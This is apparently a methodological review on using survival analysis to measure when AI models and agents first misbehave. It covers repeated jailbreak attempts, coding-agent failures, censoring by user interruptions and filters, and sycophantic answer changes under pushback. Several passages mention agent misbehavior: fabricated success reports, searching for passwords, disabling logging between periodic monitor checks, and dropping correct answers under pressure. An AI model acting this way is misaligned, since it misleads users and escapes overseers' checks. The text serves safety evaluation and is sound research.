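Topol describes Phi-3's hazard as decreasing and those of Llama and Qwen as largely constant. The Llama estimate rests on only six harmful replies and the Qwen estimate on four, so they provide little evidence about whether the hazard rises or falls. Topol suggests that Phi-3's high hazard over the first six attempts marks a critical window in which the model's safety training weakens, and that resetting the context then might help.

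Whether that is plausible depends on whether the model could see the earlier attempts. The protocol starts a fresh conversation for each prompt and then repeats the trial, but it is unclear whether each repetition also gets a fresh conversation. Topol contrasts the study with work on multi-turn conversations, which suggests that each repetition does. If so, the model has no memory of earlier attempts and cannot weaken between attempt 1 and attempt 6. Each prompt then has a constant hazard, and the decline must come from differences between prompts or from chance. Resetting the context would have no effect, since every attempt already starts with an empty one.

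If the conversation did carry over between attempts, the hazard for a single prompt could itself change. After five refusals in its context, a model might become more likely to refuse again, or repeated requests might eventually lead it to comply. The published survival curves can't distinguish either possibility from a mix of prompts with different constant hazards.

Phi-3's results show large differences between prompts. After five attempts, it had given a harmful reply to 15 of the 20 prompts about misinformation, but to only 4 of the 20 about illegal activities. Misinformation prompts therefore fell from a third of the risk set at the first attempt to 5 of 34 at the sixth. The hazard also declined within each category, though prompts in the same category can differ too. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* shows that the chance of a safe reply from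 Llama 3.2 3B, one of Topol's three models, also varies across harmful prompts, and gives the distribution.

Judge errors are another difficulty, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make one. Topol's judge disagreed with human labels in 17% of cases on a separate dataset. If it wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a completely safe model would appear to fail on about 10% of prompts within ten attempts, which is as high as the rate for Llama.

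### Real coding sessions

Data from real use are closer to what operators care about, but so far they provide little information about when in a session misbehavior occurs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They counted an episode of misalignment when the developer visibly objected to or corrected what the agent had done. There were 0.132 episodes per user turn in code editors and 0.051 on the command line. The study doesn't break these rates down by position in the session, but its records include quotations with turn numbers, which would make a rough onset curve possible.

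Such a curve would show when the developer objected, which can be several turns after the misbehavior. It might also undercount late episodes, because only long sessions have late turns and the researchers shortened the agent's messages most in those sessions. To save space, they kept up to 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions but only 500 in very long ones before a language model searched for episodes. They kept the developers' messages in full, which should limit the problem.

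The study does contain evidence that risk differs between projects. After a session with misalignment, the next session in the same code repository had a 51.9% chance of misalignment, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Something may carry over from one session to the next, such as an unfixed bug. But lasting differences between repositories could also produce these numbers, for example if half of the repositories had misalignment in 62% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, with every session independent of the one before.

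### Designs that separate the explanations

Running the same case many times is the most direct way to test whether a falling hazard is due to a mixture. In the example with 1,000 cases, a tester who ran one of the risky cases 100 times would see a hazard of about 20% at both step 1 and step 10. The later estimate would be rough, because only about 13 of the 100 runs would still be at risk.

In BLINDSPOT, GPT-4o failed in 23% of configurations (a scenario combined with an attack) when each was run once, and failed at least once in 42% when each was run five times. If all configurations had been equally likely to produce a failure, the five-run figure would have been 1 − 0.77^5, or 73%. The lower observed figure shows that a minority of configurations accounted for most of the failures.

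Statisticians call unobserved differences of this kind frailty. A frailty model adds a term for each case to the discrete-time regression:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + βx + u

Here u is a random effect, a number that is the same for all runs of one case and varies between cases, usually with a normal distribution around zero. The model estimates how widely u varies. With u included, the baseline α(t) describes how risk changes over time within a case.

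A simpler frailty model fits the BLINDSPOT figures. In this model, each configuration has its own constant chance of failure per run, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Among configurations that have not yet failed, the pooled hazard at run k is then a/(a + b + k − 1). Setting a to 0.20 and b to 0.68 reproduces both the 23% and the 42%. The pooled hazard falls from 23% at the first run to 11%, 7%, 5% and 4% at the next four, although every run starts afresh and no configuration becomes safer. Because the model has two parameters, matching two figures does not test it. A test would need the failure rates after two, three and four runs.

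Frailty models need repeated runs of each case to be reliable. With only one run per case, a falling α(t) with identical cases and a constant α(t) with very different cases can explain the same falling curve, so the choice between them depends on what the tester assumes about the distribution of u. With repeated runs, the tester can use the data to choose, because a case with a high u tends to fail repeatedly. Bogdanov and colleagues' data would suit a frailty model, since their runs cover 512 combinations of model and condition with about 165 runs each. Their published regression adjusts for model and condition but has no random effect.

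Runs of the same case can also differ. One run may happen to choose a cautious plan at step 2 and stay safe because of it, while another chooses a reckless plan. The tester can examine this by restoring several runs at a later step and continuing each many times, as in the method for estimating the point of commitment.

Resetting the context tests whether the run's history caused the hazard to fall. Suppose the tester randomly divides all runs that reach step 10 safely into two groups. One group continues with its full history, and the other continues the same task in the same environment with the earlier conversation removed. If the hazard fell from 10.5% to 3.4% only because risky cases dropped out, it should stay near 3.4% in both groups, since a reset doesn't turn a safe case into a risky one. If the history had made the agents safer, the hazard should return to around 10.5% after the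 reset. About 200 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Only 52% of runs in the example reach step 10, so the tester would have to start nearly 800.

A reset must not remove information that the agent needs to behave safely. If the user said at the start that the agent must ask before deleting anything, clearing the conversation would remove that rule, much as a long conversation buries such rules in the GHOST failures. The tester should therefore restate the user's rules in both groups. Otherwise, a higher hazard after the reset might mean only that the agent no longer had those rules.

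## Predicting the first failure from the run so far

An operator watching a live run wants to know how likely it is to go wrong soon. Each step adds new evidence, such as a fifth failed command in a row, which may be a bad sign. Survival models can use this evidence through time-varying covariates, which are characteristics that can change during a run. In the table with one row per step, each row holds the covariate's value at that step, such as the number of failed commands so far.

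A covariate can also switch on partway through a run. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses such covariates for research agents that come across leaked benchmark material. Each covariate is 0 until a certain kind of leak occurs and 1 afterward. The event is the agent's first correct answer, so a high hazard after a leak means that the agent tends to answer correctly soon after it.

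### Three kinds of survival model

Cox's proportional hazards model multiplies a shared baseline hazard h₀(t) by a factor that depends on the current covariates x(t):

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx(t))

The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which the hazard changes when x rises by one unit. If the ratio for failed commands is 2, a run with a 3% hazard would have a 6% hazard if it had one more failed command.

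The software estimates β by comparing each run that fails only with the other runs at risk at the same step, using each run's current covariates (Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson, 2026, *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*). Suppose three runs are at risk, one with x = 1 and two with x = 0, and the hazard ratio is 3. The model gives the run with x = 1 a 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60%, chance of being the one that fails. The software chooses the β that makes the observed failures most likely.

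Accelerated failure time models describe the waiting time itself:

log T = βx + σε

Here ε is random noise, σ sets how widely the waiting times vary, and x includes a constant. The acceleration factor, exp(β), multiplies every waiting time when x rises by one unit. With a factor of 0.5, the median falls from six turns to three, and the time by which a quarter of runs have failed falls from four turns to two. An acceleration factor below 1 therefore means earlier failure, unlike a hazard ratio below 1, which means lower risk.

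The distribution of ε sets the shape of the survival curve. Normal noise gives a log-normal curve, whose hazard typically rises and then falls. Other choices give the Weibull and log-logistic curves that researchers fitted to METR's data. The Weibull model is also a proportional hazards model. Its hazard is (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1), with λ = exp(βx) and k = 1/σ, so multiplying every waiting time by a multiplies the hazard by a^(−k) at every t. For example, if k = 1.5, halving every waiting time multiplies the hazard by about 2.8 throughout the run.

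A random survival forest has no formula for the effect of a covariate. It combines many decision trees:

1. For each tree, the software draws a random sample of runs, with replacement.
2. It splits the sample into two groups, then splits those groups again, and so on. At each split it considers a few randomly chosen covariates and picks the division that best separates early failures from late ones.
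3. In each final group, it adds up failures divided by runs at risk, d/r, over all steps so far. This gives the cumulative hazard H(t).
4. To make a prediction for a new run, it finds the run's group in every tree, averages the values of H(t), and estimates survival as exp(−H(t)).

For the ten runs in the Kaplan–Meier example, H(6) is 2/10 + 1/6, or 0.367, which gives a survival estimate of 0.69 instead of 0.67.

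### Predicting when a model abandons a correct answer

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li and colleagues fitted all three kinds of model to conversation data. The data contain 36,951 turns, from 700 multiple-choice questions in 39 subjects and nine language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4. The event is the first wrong answer after a correct start, and conversations with no wrong answer by the eighth pushback message count as censored.

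The pushback comes from a benchmark that Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Firm or Fickle?* The benchmark has eight message templates. One asks "Are you sure?", while others insult the model, claim expertise or propose a particular wrong answer.

The main covariates measure how much the meaning of the user's messages changes. The researchers converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and defined the drift between two messages as one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Identical messages have a drift of 0, and unrelated ones have a drift near 1. Prompt-to-prompt drift, D(t), compares a message with the one before it. Context-to-prompt drift compares it with the average of all earlier messages. Cumulative drift adds up the jumps so far:

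C(t) = D(2) + D(3) + … + D(t)

The researchers trained the survival models on 80% of the conversations, tested them on the rest, and measured accuracy in two ways. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of conversations in which the one with the higher predicted risk fails first, and guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome, which is 1 for survival and 0 for failure. A lower score is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

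| Survival model | Concordance | Average Brier score | Brier score at turn 4 | Brier score at turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, basic version | 0.861 | 0.344 | 0.366 | 0.446 |
| Weibull | 0.874 | 0.180 | 0.267 | 0.027 |
| Log-normal | 0.872 | 0.180 | 0.265 | 0.000 |
| Log-logistic | 0.874 | 0.187 | 0.266 | 0.062 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 | 0.262 | 0.084 |

Letting the effect of drift differ between language models improved the Weibull model's average Brier score to 0.175, the best in the study, but slightly reduced its concordance, to 0.869.

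In the Cox analysis, abrupt jumps between messages were associated with a higher hazard, with hazard ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o. A hazard ratio refers to a change of one unit, so unless the researchers rescaled drift, GPT-4o's hazard is 4.6 times as high when consecutive messages are unrelated as when they are identical. A jump of 0.2 would then multiply its hazard by 4.6^0.2, or about 1.4. Context-to-prompt drift had ratios of about 1.1 to 3.1. Cumulative drift had ratios of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, and the researchers concluded that it protects against failure.

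They also tested whether the hazard ratios stayed constant over the conversation. The ratio for prompt-to-prompt drift changed (p = 0.032 in the basic Cox model and 0.021 in the larger one), as did the differences between language models in the effect of drift (p = 0.003). The test found no clear change for cumulative drift. In a revised version of the paper, Li and colleagues therefore treat the Cox ratios mainly as descriptions of average effects and base their main conclusions on the other two kinds of model.

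Li and colleagues built a warning system from an accelerated failure time model that estimates the risk at every turn. They report that it flagged most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alerts. The lead time has to be judged together with the false alerts, because an alarm that went off at the first message of every conversation would catch every failure even earlier.

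Alerts are less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose a system raises an alert in 80% of failing conversations and 20% of surviving ones. If 60% of conversations fail, it produces 480 correct alerts and 80 false ones per 1,000 conversations, so 86% of its alerts are correct. If only 5% fail, it produces 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so only 17% are correct.

### A perfect score at the last turn

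The log-normal model's Brier scores are suspicious. At turn 4 the model did slightly worse than a constant prediction of 50%, and at turn 8 its score was apparently perfect. Predicting whether a conversation will survive all eight turns should be hard, since that requires predicting every late failure correctly.

One possible explanation is that the covariates reveal the outcome. A standard accelerated failure time model needs one set of covariates per run, because T is a single number. Li and colleagues used summaries of each conversation. If a summary stops at the first wrong answer, the total drift reveals roughly how many turns the conversation lasted, which is what the model is supposed to predict. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* describes a similar problem in medicine. If researchers classify patients by their average weight over the whole follow-up, a patient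 who lost weight because of undiagnosed heart disease may be placed in the normal-weight group.

The scoring is another possible explanation. Every surviving conversation is censored at turn 8, and the usual Brier score for survival data gives no weight to conversations that are already censored. If the software counted survivors as censored by turn 8, the score included only the failed conversations. A model that predicted failure for every conversation would then score a perfect zero. Both explanations are inferences from the published numbers, and confirming either would require checking the code.

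The baseline hazard in a Cox model can rise as steeply as the data require, because the proportional hazards assumption only fixes the ratio between the hazards of different runs. Li and colleagues argue, however, that the risk of failure accelerates under pressure in a way that proportional hazards models cannot capture, and that the advantage of accelerated failure time models is therefore "not merely a statistical artifact". But the Weibull model, which had the best scores, also has proportional hazards.

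The Cox models are also a poor standard of comparison. Their concordance was nearly as high as that of the other models, so they put the conversations in roughly the right order. But their probabilities were badly wrong, with average Brier scores worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% prediction would get. A mistake in calculating the probabilities seems a more likely cause than hazard ratios that change over time, since a Cox model estimates its baseline from the data.

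The concordance of 0.874 may also be inflated. Calculating it requires a single risk score per conversation, but time-varying covariates give a new score at every turn. A score based on the last observed turn, or on a summary of the whole conversation, can reveal how long the conversation lasted.

### Why accumulated drift can look protective

Cumulative drift can only grow, so longer conversations tend to end with more of it. Suppose each message after the first adds 0.5 to the total, and the hazard is 20% at every turn regardless of drift. If we call a conversation "high-drift" when its final total is at least 2, it has to reach turn 5 to qualify. Every low-drift conversation therefore fails within the first four turns and no high-drift conversation does, so high drift appears to prevent early failure completely, even though drift has no effect on the hazard.

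Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias, because the members of a group cannot have died before they qualified for it. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* gives the example of a study in which Oscar-winning actors lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. The winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that accounted for this found no significant difference.

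*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) uses simplified numbers from a study of inhaled steroids for lung disease. The study counted patients as users if they filled a prescription within 90 days of leaving the hospital. Users and non-users each had 9,000 person-years of follow-up, with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users, so the users' death rate was 0.71 times that of the non-users. But about 1,500 of the users' person-years came before their first prescription, when they were not yet taking the drug. Anyone who died while waiting would have counted as a non-user. Moving those years to the non-users gives both groups 13.3 deaths per 100 person-years, and the apparent benefit disappears.

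A drug's cumulative dose is an even closer parallel to cumulative drift. In *Statistical methods for elimination of guarantee-time bias in cohort studies*, Cho, Chae and colleagues (2017) simulated a drug with no effect. When they grouped patients by final total dose, a Cox model found a significant effect of moderate and high doses in all 1,000 simulations. When they instead used the dose taken so far at each point in time, the model found a significant effect in only 43 to 59 of 1,000, about the 5% expected by chance. They then studied the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in the records of 47,738 Korean patients. Patients with a high total dose appeared to have less than half the hazard of liver cancer (a hazard ratio of 0.44), but with the dose so far, the ratio was 0.78 and no longer significant.

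Whether this bias explains Li and colleagues' result depends on how they calculated drift. Their Cox model, as they describe it, avoids the bias because it uses the running total and compares conversations only at the same turn. Their accelerated failure time models could have the bias if the drift summaries stop at the first wrong answer. If the summaries cover all eight messages, they include messages after the failure, which would not be available to a live monitor.

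The low hazard ratios in the Cox model therefore need another explanation, possibly the message templates. All eight messages challenge the same answer, so the user never really changes the topic. The wording is fixed except for the wrong answer that two of the messages propose, so the drift between two messages depends almost entirely on which templates they use. If every conversation used the messages in the same order, cumulative drift would be little more than a count of turns.

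The benchmark reduces this problem in one of its two experiments by shuffling the order of the messages. (The other repeats a single message, so the drift is close to zero.) But after shuffling, drift still carries information about the messages. By turn 8 the user has sent seven of the eight templates, and the running total partly reveals which one is left. If "Are you sure?" tends to be the one left when the total is large, the hazard may be low because that message is mild, not because the earlier drift protected the model.

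The two drift covariates also overlap, because the running total includes the latest jump. Let β₁ be the coefficient of the latest jump and β₂ that of the total. Since C(t) = C(t − 1) + D(t),

β₁D(t) + β₂C(t) = (β₁ + β₂)D(t) + β₂C(t − 1)

With the other covariates held fixed, β₂ therefore compares conversations that have the same latest jump but different earlier ones. A negative β₂ means that conversations with larger earlier jumps have a lower current hazard. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model adapts after surviving several shifts, or that the pressure fades. But large jumps may also have caused the most failure-prone conversations to fail early, leaving conversations that are less prone to failure, as in the previous section.

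The paper's risk groups seem to contradict the protective effect. It defines the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift and reports a median survival of 4.2 turns for them, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. The definition may be a mistake, and the researchers may have grouped conversations by predicted risk instead. Both results could also be true, because the hazard ratio adjusts for the latest jump and the group comparison does not. In that case, high cumulative drift would still be a bad sign for an operator who knew nothing else about the conversation.

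### Landmarking

Landmarking avoids using future information by making each prediction only from what was known at the time. For conversations, it works as follows:

1. Choose a turn s, called the landmark.
2. Keep only the conversations that are still running and free of failure after turn s.
3. Calculate every covariate from turns 1 to s.
4. Fit a model that predicts failure within the next w turns.
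5. Repeat this for other values of s.

According to *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*, Anderson, Cain and Gelber first proposed the method to prevent immortal-time bias in cancer research, and van Houwelingen later adapted it for prediction. *Delayed kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* gives the Cox version, for times t after the landmark:

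h(t | s) = h₀(t | s) × exp(α(s)x(s))

Each landmark has its own coefficient α(s), so a covariate's effect can change from one landmark to the next. *Random survival forests for dynamic predictions of a time-to-event outcome* combines landmarking with survival forests instead.

Suppose 1,000 conversations each have a hazard of 20% per turn. In half of them, each new message adds 0.4 to the total drift, and in the other half, 0.6. About 410 conversations are still consistent after turn 4, half with a total drift of 1.2 and half with 1.8. In both halves, 36% fail within the next two turns. The comparison correctly shows no effect of total drift, because both groups had to survive the same four turns to be included.

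A Cox model with running totals also removes the bias. *Analytical challenges in estimating the effect of exposures* (Evans, Pike and colleagues, 2021) used one to study patients with bloodstream infections. A patient who died on day 3 had little time to move between wards, so the total number of moves partly reflected how long the patient survived. The researchers therefore gave each patient one row of data per day, with the number of moves so far. Cho and colleagues recommend such models over landmarking for estimating the effect of a cumulative dose, because the models were less biased in their simulations.

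Estimating at turn 4 the chance that a run survives through turn 8 with a Cox model with time-varying covariates would require the drift at turns 5 to 8, which nobody knows yet. A landmark model needs only the values at turn 4. Its coefficient for drift has a different meaning, because drift may change after turn 4. *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression* (Putter and van Houwelingen, 2016) derives how the two models' coefficients are related.

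The choice of landmark also affects how much data is available. At turn 2, each conversation has had only one jump between messages, so there is little drift to compare. By turn 7, many failures have already happened, and a landmark analysis leaves them out.

A fairer test of Li and colleagues' models would fit a landmark model at each turn from 1 to 7, report the accuracy of each, and compare it with a baseline that uses only the language model's identity and the message templates so far. If drift didn't improve on that baseline, it probably predicted failure only because it reflected the messages. The test set should also contain different questions from the training set. Li and colleagues split the data by conversation, so a survival model could be trained on one language model's answers to a question and tested on another's answers to the same question.

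Even accurate landmark predictions wouldn't show that drift protects against failure. To test that, a tester could write two versions of each message, equally forceful but with different amounts of drift, and randomly assign conversations to a version. Both groups would then receive the same messages in later turns. If accumulated drift protects against failure, the high-drift group should have a lower hazard in those turns. The comparison should count failures from the start of every conversation, because the conversations that survive the early turns may no longer be alike across the two groups.

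## Runs that end before anything goes wrong

In Li and colleagues' study of pushback, every conversation without a wrong answer ended at the eighth message. Agent runs often end less predictably, such as when a command freezes or a worried user stops them. This kind of censoring is called right-censoring because, on a timeline drawn from left to right, any onset lies to the right of the last observed step.

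Censoring does not bias a survival curve if the runs that stop at each step were just as likely to fail next as the runs that continue. Statisticians call such censoring non-informative.

Suppose 1,000 runs are still safe after step 5. A hundred of them look suspicious, perhaps because the agent has started searching for passwords, and each of these has a 30% chance of misbehaving at step 6. The other 900 each have a 1% chance. If every run continues, 30 + 9 = 39 misbehave, so the hazard is 3.9%. Now suppose users stop 80 of the suspicious runs after step 5. Of the 920 runs that continue, 6 + 9 = 15 misbehave, so the tester estimates a hazard of 1.6%. That estimate may be fine for predicting misbehavior under equally watchful users, but it is far too low for an agent that works overnight with nobody watching.

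A tester who recorded which runs looked suspicious can correct the estimate by weighting. Only one in five suspicious runs continued, so each one that did counts five times, which gives (6 × 5 + 9)/1,000, or 3.9% again. This works only if some suspicious runs continue and if users didn't pick out the worst of them to stop.

### Why observation stops

| Reason for stopping | Runs it tends to remove | Likely error in the estimated hazard |
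|---|---|---|
| Step limit set in advance | All that remain | None, if time is in steps |
| Full context window | Wordy runs and runs with many retries | Too low |
| Time-out | Runs stuck in a loop, or waiting for a slow server | Too low in the first case, little in the second |
| Human interruption | Runs that look wrong, slow or unhelpful | Too low if users react to warning signs |
| Automatic block | Runs that are about to break a rule | Far too low |
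| Tester abandons runs that look safe, to save money | The safest runs | Too high |

A fixed step limit is harmless when time is measured in steps, because it applies to every run regardless of how the run is going. But it can distort a curve that measures time in tokens. With a limit of 50 steps, a run that writes 100 tokens per step stops at 5,000 tokens and a run that writes 400 per step stops at 20,000, so beyond 5,000 tokens the curve describes only the wordier runs.

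The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent that keeps retrying a failed command fills it sooner than one whose commands work. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated success usually begins once a coding run is beyond recovery, so runs full of retries may be where a lie is most likely. Ending them when the window is full would then hide some of the risk late in a run.

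Automatic blocks cause the largest error. If a filter stops every forbidden command and the tester treats those runs as censored, an agent that attempts a violation in every run has an estimated hazard of zero. Counting the blocked attempt as the failure fixes this. A reviewer should first check for false alarms, and runs that the filter stopped over a harmless command can stay censored.

### How often people interrupt coding agents

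*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted about 4.5% of turns. The rate ranged only from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the final code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users who had completed about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%.

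The Claude Code sessions that Tang and colleagues analyzed had a median of five user messages. If each turn had an independent 4.5% chance of an interruption, 21% of five-turn sessions would contain at least one. At 9% per turn, 38% would.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than suspicion, and many interruptions don't end the run. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's study, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who makes a correction may have seen trouble coming, whereas impatience with a slow agent probably has little to do with misbehavior. Because the agent continues under new instructions after a correction, a tester who wants the hazard of an unassisted agent should censor the run there, while one who is studying agent and user together should keep observing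 it.

New users interrupt Claude Code less often than experienced users, but they may stop at least as many dangerous actions. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and experienced users turn this off more often. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad command before it runs, so they have less need to interrupt.

There is some evidence that interruptions are concentrated in bad sessions. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common problems was an interruption that ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. But an unfinished session is likely to get a low rating whatever the user's reason for ending it, so this is weak evidence that the agent was about to do something worse.

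Tang and colleagues counted only visible objections, so they missed cases where developers silently rejected the work or fixed the code themselves. When a developer loses trust and closes the window, the log looks like that of a safe run that ended early.

Other agents work mostly unattended. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by GitHub's Copilot agent, and 58% had no human intervention. Human interruptions can't have cut short the riskiest of those runs, but failures may have gone unnoticed because nobody was watching.

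### Occasional checks and late starts

Sometimes the tester knows that a failure occurred but not exactly when. Suppose a monitor inspects a server every ten steps and finds unauthorized changes at step 30 that were not there at step 20. The onset is interval-censored, because it could be at any step from 21 to 30. The run contributes S(20) − S(30) to the likelihood, following the same rule used when annotators mark a range of steps.

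Recording the onset at step 30 instead would distort the curve. If the true hazard were 1% at every step, the estimated hazard would be zero for nine steps and then jump to 9.6% at the tenth, and failures would appear about four and a half steps late on average. Occasional checks can also miss failures, such as when an agent turns off the server's logging at step 12 and restores it at step 18, between the inspections at steps 10 and 20.

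With delayed entry, the beginning of a run is missing instead of the end. Testers often start an agent partway through a task, with a prepared history in place of the early steps. If that history covers 30 steps, the run should enter the risk set at step 31. The agent could not fail before then, so counting the run from step 1 adds 30 steps of guaranteed safety, much like the time patients had to survive before filling a prescription. If 100 runs start at step 1 with a hazard of 1%, adding 100 late starters to the early risk sets cuts the estimated hazard at step 1 to 0.5%.

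*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of agents that navigate websites, uses a design of this kind. The researchers let the agent complete a task and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to a set fraction of its length, inserted a new message from the user, and let the agent continue. Using a fraction makes tasks of different lengths comparable, but it makes any curve plotted by step harder to interpret. The halfway point is step 10 of a 20-step run and step 50 of a 100-step run, so all the late starts come from long tasks. If the agent fails more often after late starts, the cause could be the longer tasks rather than the later position.

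Starting runs late, from a prepared history, is useful because few ordinary runs last long enough to give a good estimate of the risk at step 50. But the prepared histories must resemble those of runs that reach that step without misbehavior. A history the tester wrote by hand, with a polite user and no failed commands, may not.

### Datasets that contain only failures

Some collections, such as Who&When and the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues labeled, leave out the safe runs entirely. Such data show where failures fall among the runs that failed. For a run observed up to step L, that distribution is

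P(T = t | T ≤ L) = h(t) × S(t − 1) / (1 − S(L))

The denominator is the overall probability of failure, which we can't estimate from failed runs alone. If every hazard were a tenth as large, the failure rate would fall sharply, but the distribution of failure positions would look almost the same.

Treating the failed runs as a complete sample produces a hazard that rises no matter what the agent does. Suppose the true hazard is 1% at each of 20 steps, so that 18% of runs fail:

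| Step | True hazard | Share of all failures | Hazard calculated from failed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 11 | 1% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 4.5% | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because every run in the dataset that hasn't failed by step 19 must fail at step 20. Anyone who publishes failed runs should therefore also publish the lengths of the runs that didn't fail, so readers can calculate the real hazard.

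### Medians that the data never reached

The median survival time is the first position at which the survival curve falls to 50% or below. If 90% of runs are still safe when observation ends, the median is unknown and is usually reported as "not reached".

Topol's study of repeated harmful prompts lists a median of two attempts for Llama 3.2 3B, even though the model resisted 90% of its prompts through all ten attempts. Topol writes that the medians come from the Kaplan–Meier curves, but they are consistent with using only the prompts that drew a harmful reply. This is clearest where only one of 20 prompts drew a harmful reply, because the "median" must then be the attempt on which it did.

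| Model and prompts | Prompts that succeeded | Published median | Median of the survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, all | 31 of 60 | 2 | Between 6 and 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, all | 6 of 60 | 2 | Not reached |
| Llama 3.2 3B, misinformation | 1 of 20 | 7 | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B, all | 4 of 60 | 6 | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B, illegal activities | 1 of 20 | 4 | Not reached |

In Topol's key, a dash in place of a median means that more than half of the prompts were censored. Nine of the twelve combinations of model and category meet that condition, but only the one with no harmful replies has a dash. The mistake affects comparisons between models. Phi-3 and Llama have the same published median, although Phi-3 gave harmful replies to five times as many prompts.

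Topol also confuses terms, calling the censoring "informative" because a model that resists ten attempts has shown some robustness. In the statistical sense, the censoring is non-informative because every trial that had not yet succeeded stopped at the same limit of ten attempts. Topol lists non-informative censoring as an assumption that might fail if the number of attempts depended on a prompt's difficulty, but a uniform limit rules this out.

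The marshmallow experiment has a different problem because its reported figures contradict each other. Bogdanov and colleagues write that 17.6% of runs took the reward, and that the median time to take it among those runs was about 17 steps. If half of those runs lasted at least 17 steps, their average would be at least 8.5. But the paper also reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps across all runs. If the 82.4% of runs that held out count as 19 steps each (the paper numbers the steps from 0 to 19), they contribute about 15.7 to that mean. This leaves 0.8 for the runs that took the reward, or about 4.6 steps each. If the runs that held out count as 20 steps each, they leave nothing for the others.

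The unrounded figure, 16.9785, can't be a median of whole steps, but it could be an average of many medians. The paper describes similar figures for its two social settings as means across cells, where a cell is one combination of model and condition. Most likely, the researchers took the median in each of the 512 cells, counting runs that never failed as if they had failed at the final step, and then averaged the results. In most cells, the median would then be the final step of the experiment. An experiment with 40 steps would give a much higher number even if the agents behaved exactly the same over the first 20.

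Testers can avoid both problems by reporting the share still safe at the end and an earlier percentile that the curve does reach. For Llama, the share of prompts that had succeeded reached a tenth between the sixth and tenth attempts.

### Calibrated bounds on the first unsafe response

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) also target an early percentile in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. Their time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, is the number of responses a model generates to one prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If each response has an independent probability p of being unsafe, the chance that T is at least L is (1 − p)^(L − 1). With p = 0.1%, the median of T is 693 responses, and the first 105 responses have a 90% chance of all being safe. Testing a claim about the first 105 responses takes far less sampling than finding the median.

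The sampling budget causes the censoring. If the tester generates C responses and all are safe, the tester knows only that T is greater than C. For a prompt with p = 0.0001%, ten responses will almost certainly all be safe. Unlike the user of a coding agent, the tester decides when sampling stops and can design the sampling so that the censoring is harmless.

The method predicts a lower bound for each new prompt, chosen so that T is at least as large as the bound for 90% of prompts. It has four steps:

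1. Train a model on one set of prompts to predict the percentiles of T from the text of a prompt. These predictions may be wrong.
2. For each prompt in a second set, the calibration set, choose the budget before generating anything. The budget is either a low predicted percentile, such as the 20th, up to a cap M, or zero. A weighted coin toss decides which, with a known probability π of sampling.
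3. For each candidate percentile, count the sampled prompts that gave an unsafe response before the predicted number, with a weight of 1/π for each. Dividing by the total number of calibration prompts gives the estimated error rate.
4. Use the highest percentile at which the estimated error rate, there and at every lower percentile, is at most 10%.

The weights work as they did in the example with the suspicious runs. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts. The tester tests all 500 with low predictions, and 30 of them turn unsafe too early. High predictions take more computation to test, so the tester tests each of the other 500 with probability 0.2, and 8 of those tested turn unsafe too early. The estimated error rate is (30 + 8 × 5)/1,000, or 7%.

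Large weights make the estimate noisy, so Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that give the smallest average weight within the overall budget. Where a prompt's probability is below 1, it is proportional to one over the square root of that prompt's budget, so a prompt that needs four times as many responses is half as likely to get them.

This kind of calibration, known as conformal prediction, gives a guarantee for any language model, however poor the predictions from the first step are. With n calibration prompts and a largest possible weight of γ, the coverage is at least

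90% − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n]

with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. The second term can be large. With 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 5%, the guarantee is about 87% if γ is 1, but only about 72% if γ is 10, which is the limit when the cap M is ten times the average budget per prompt.

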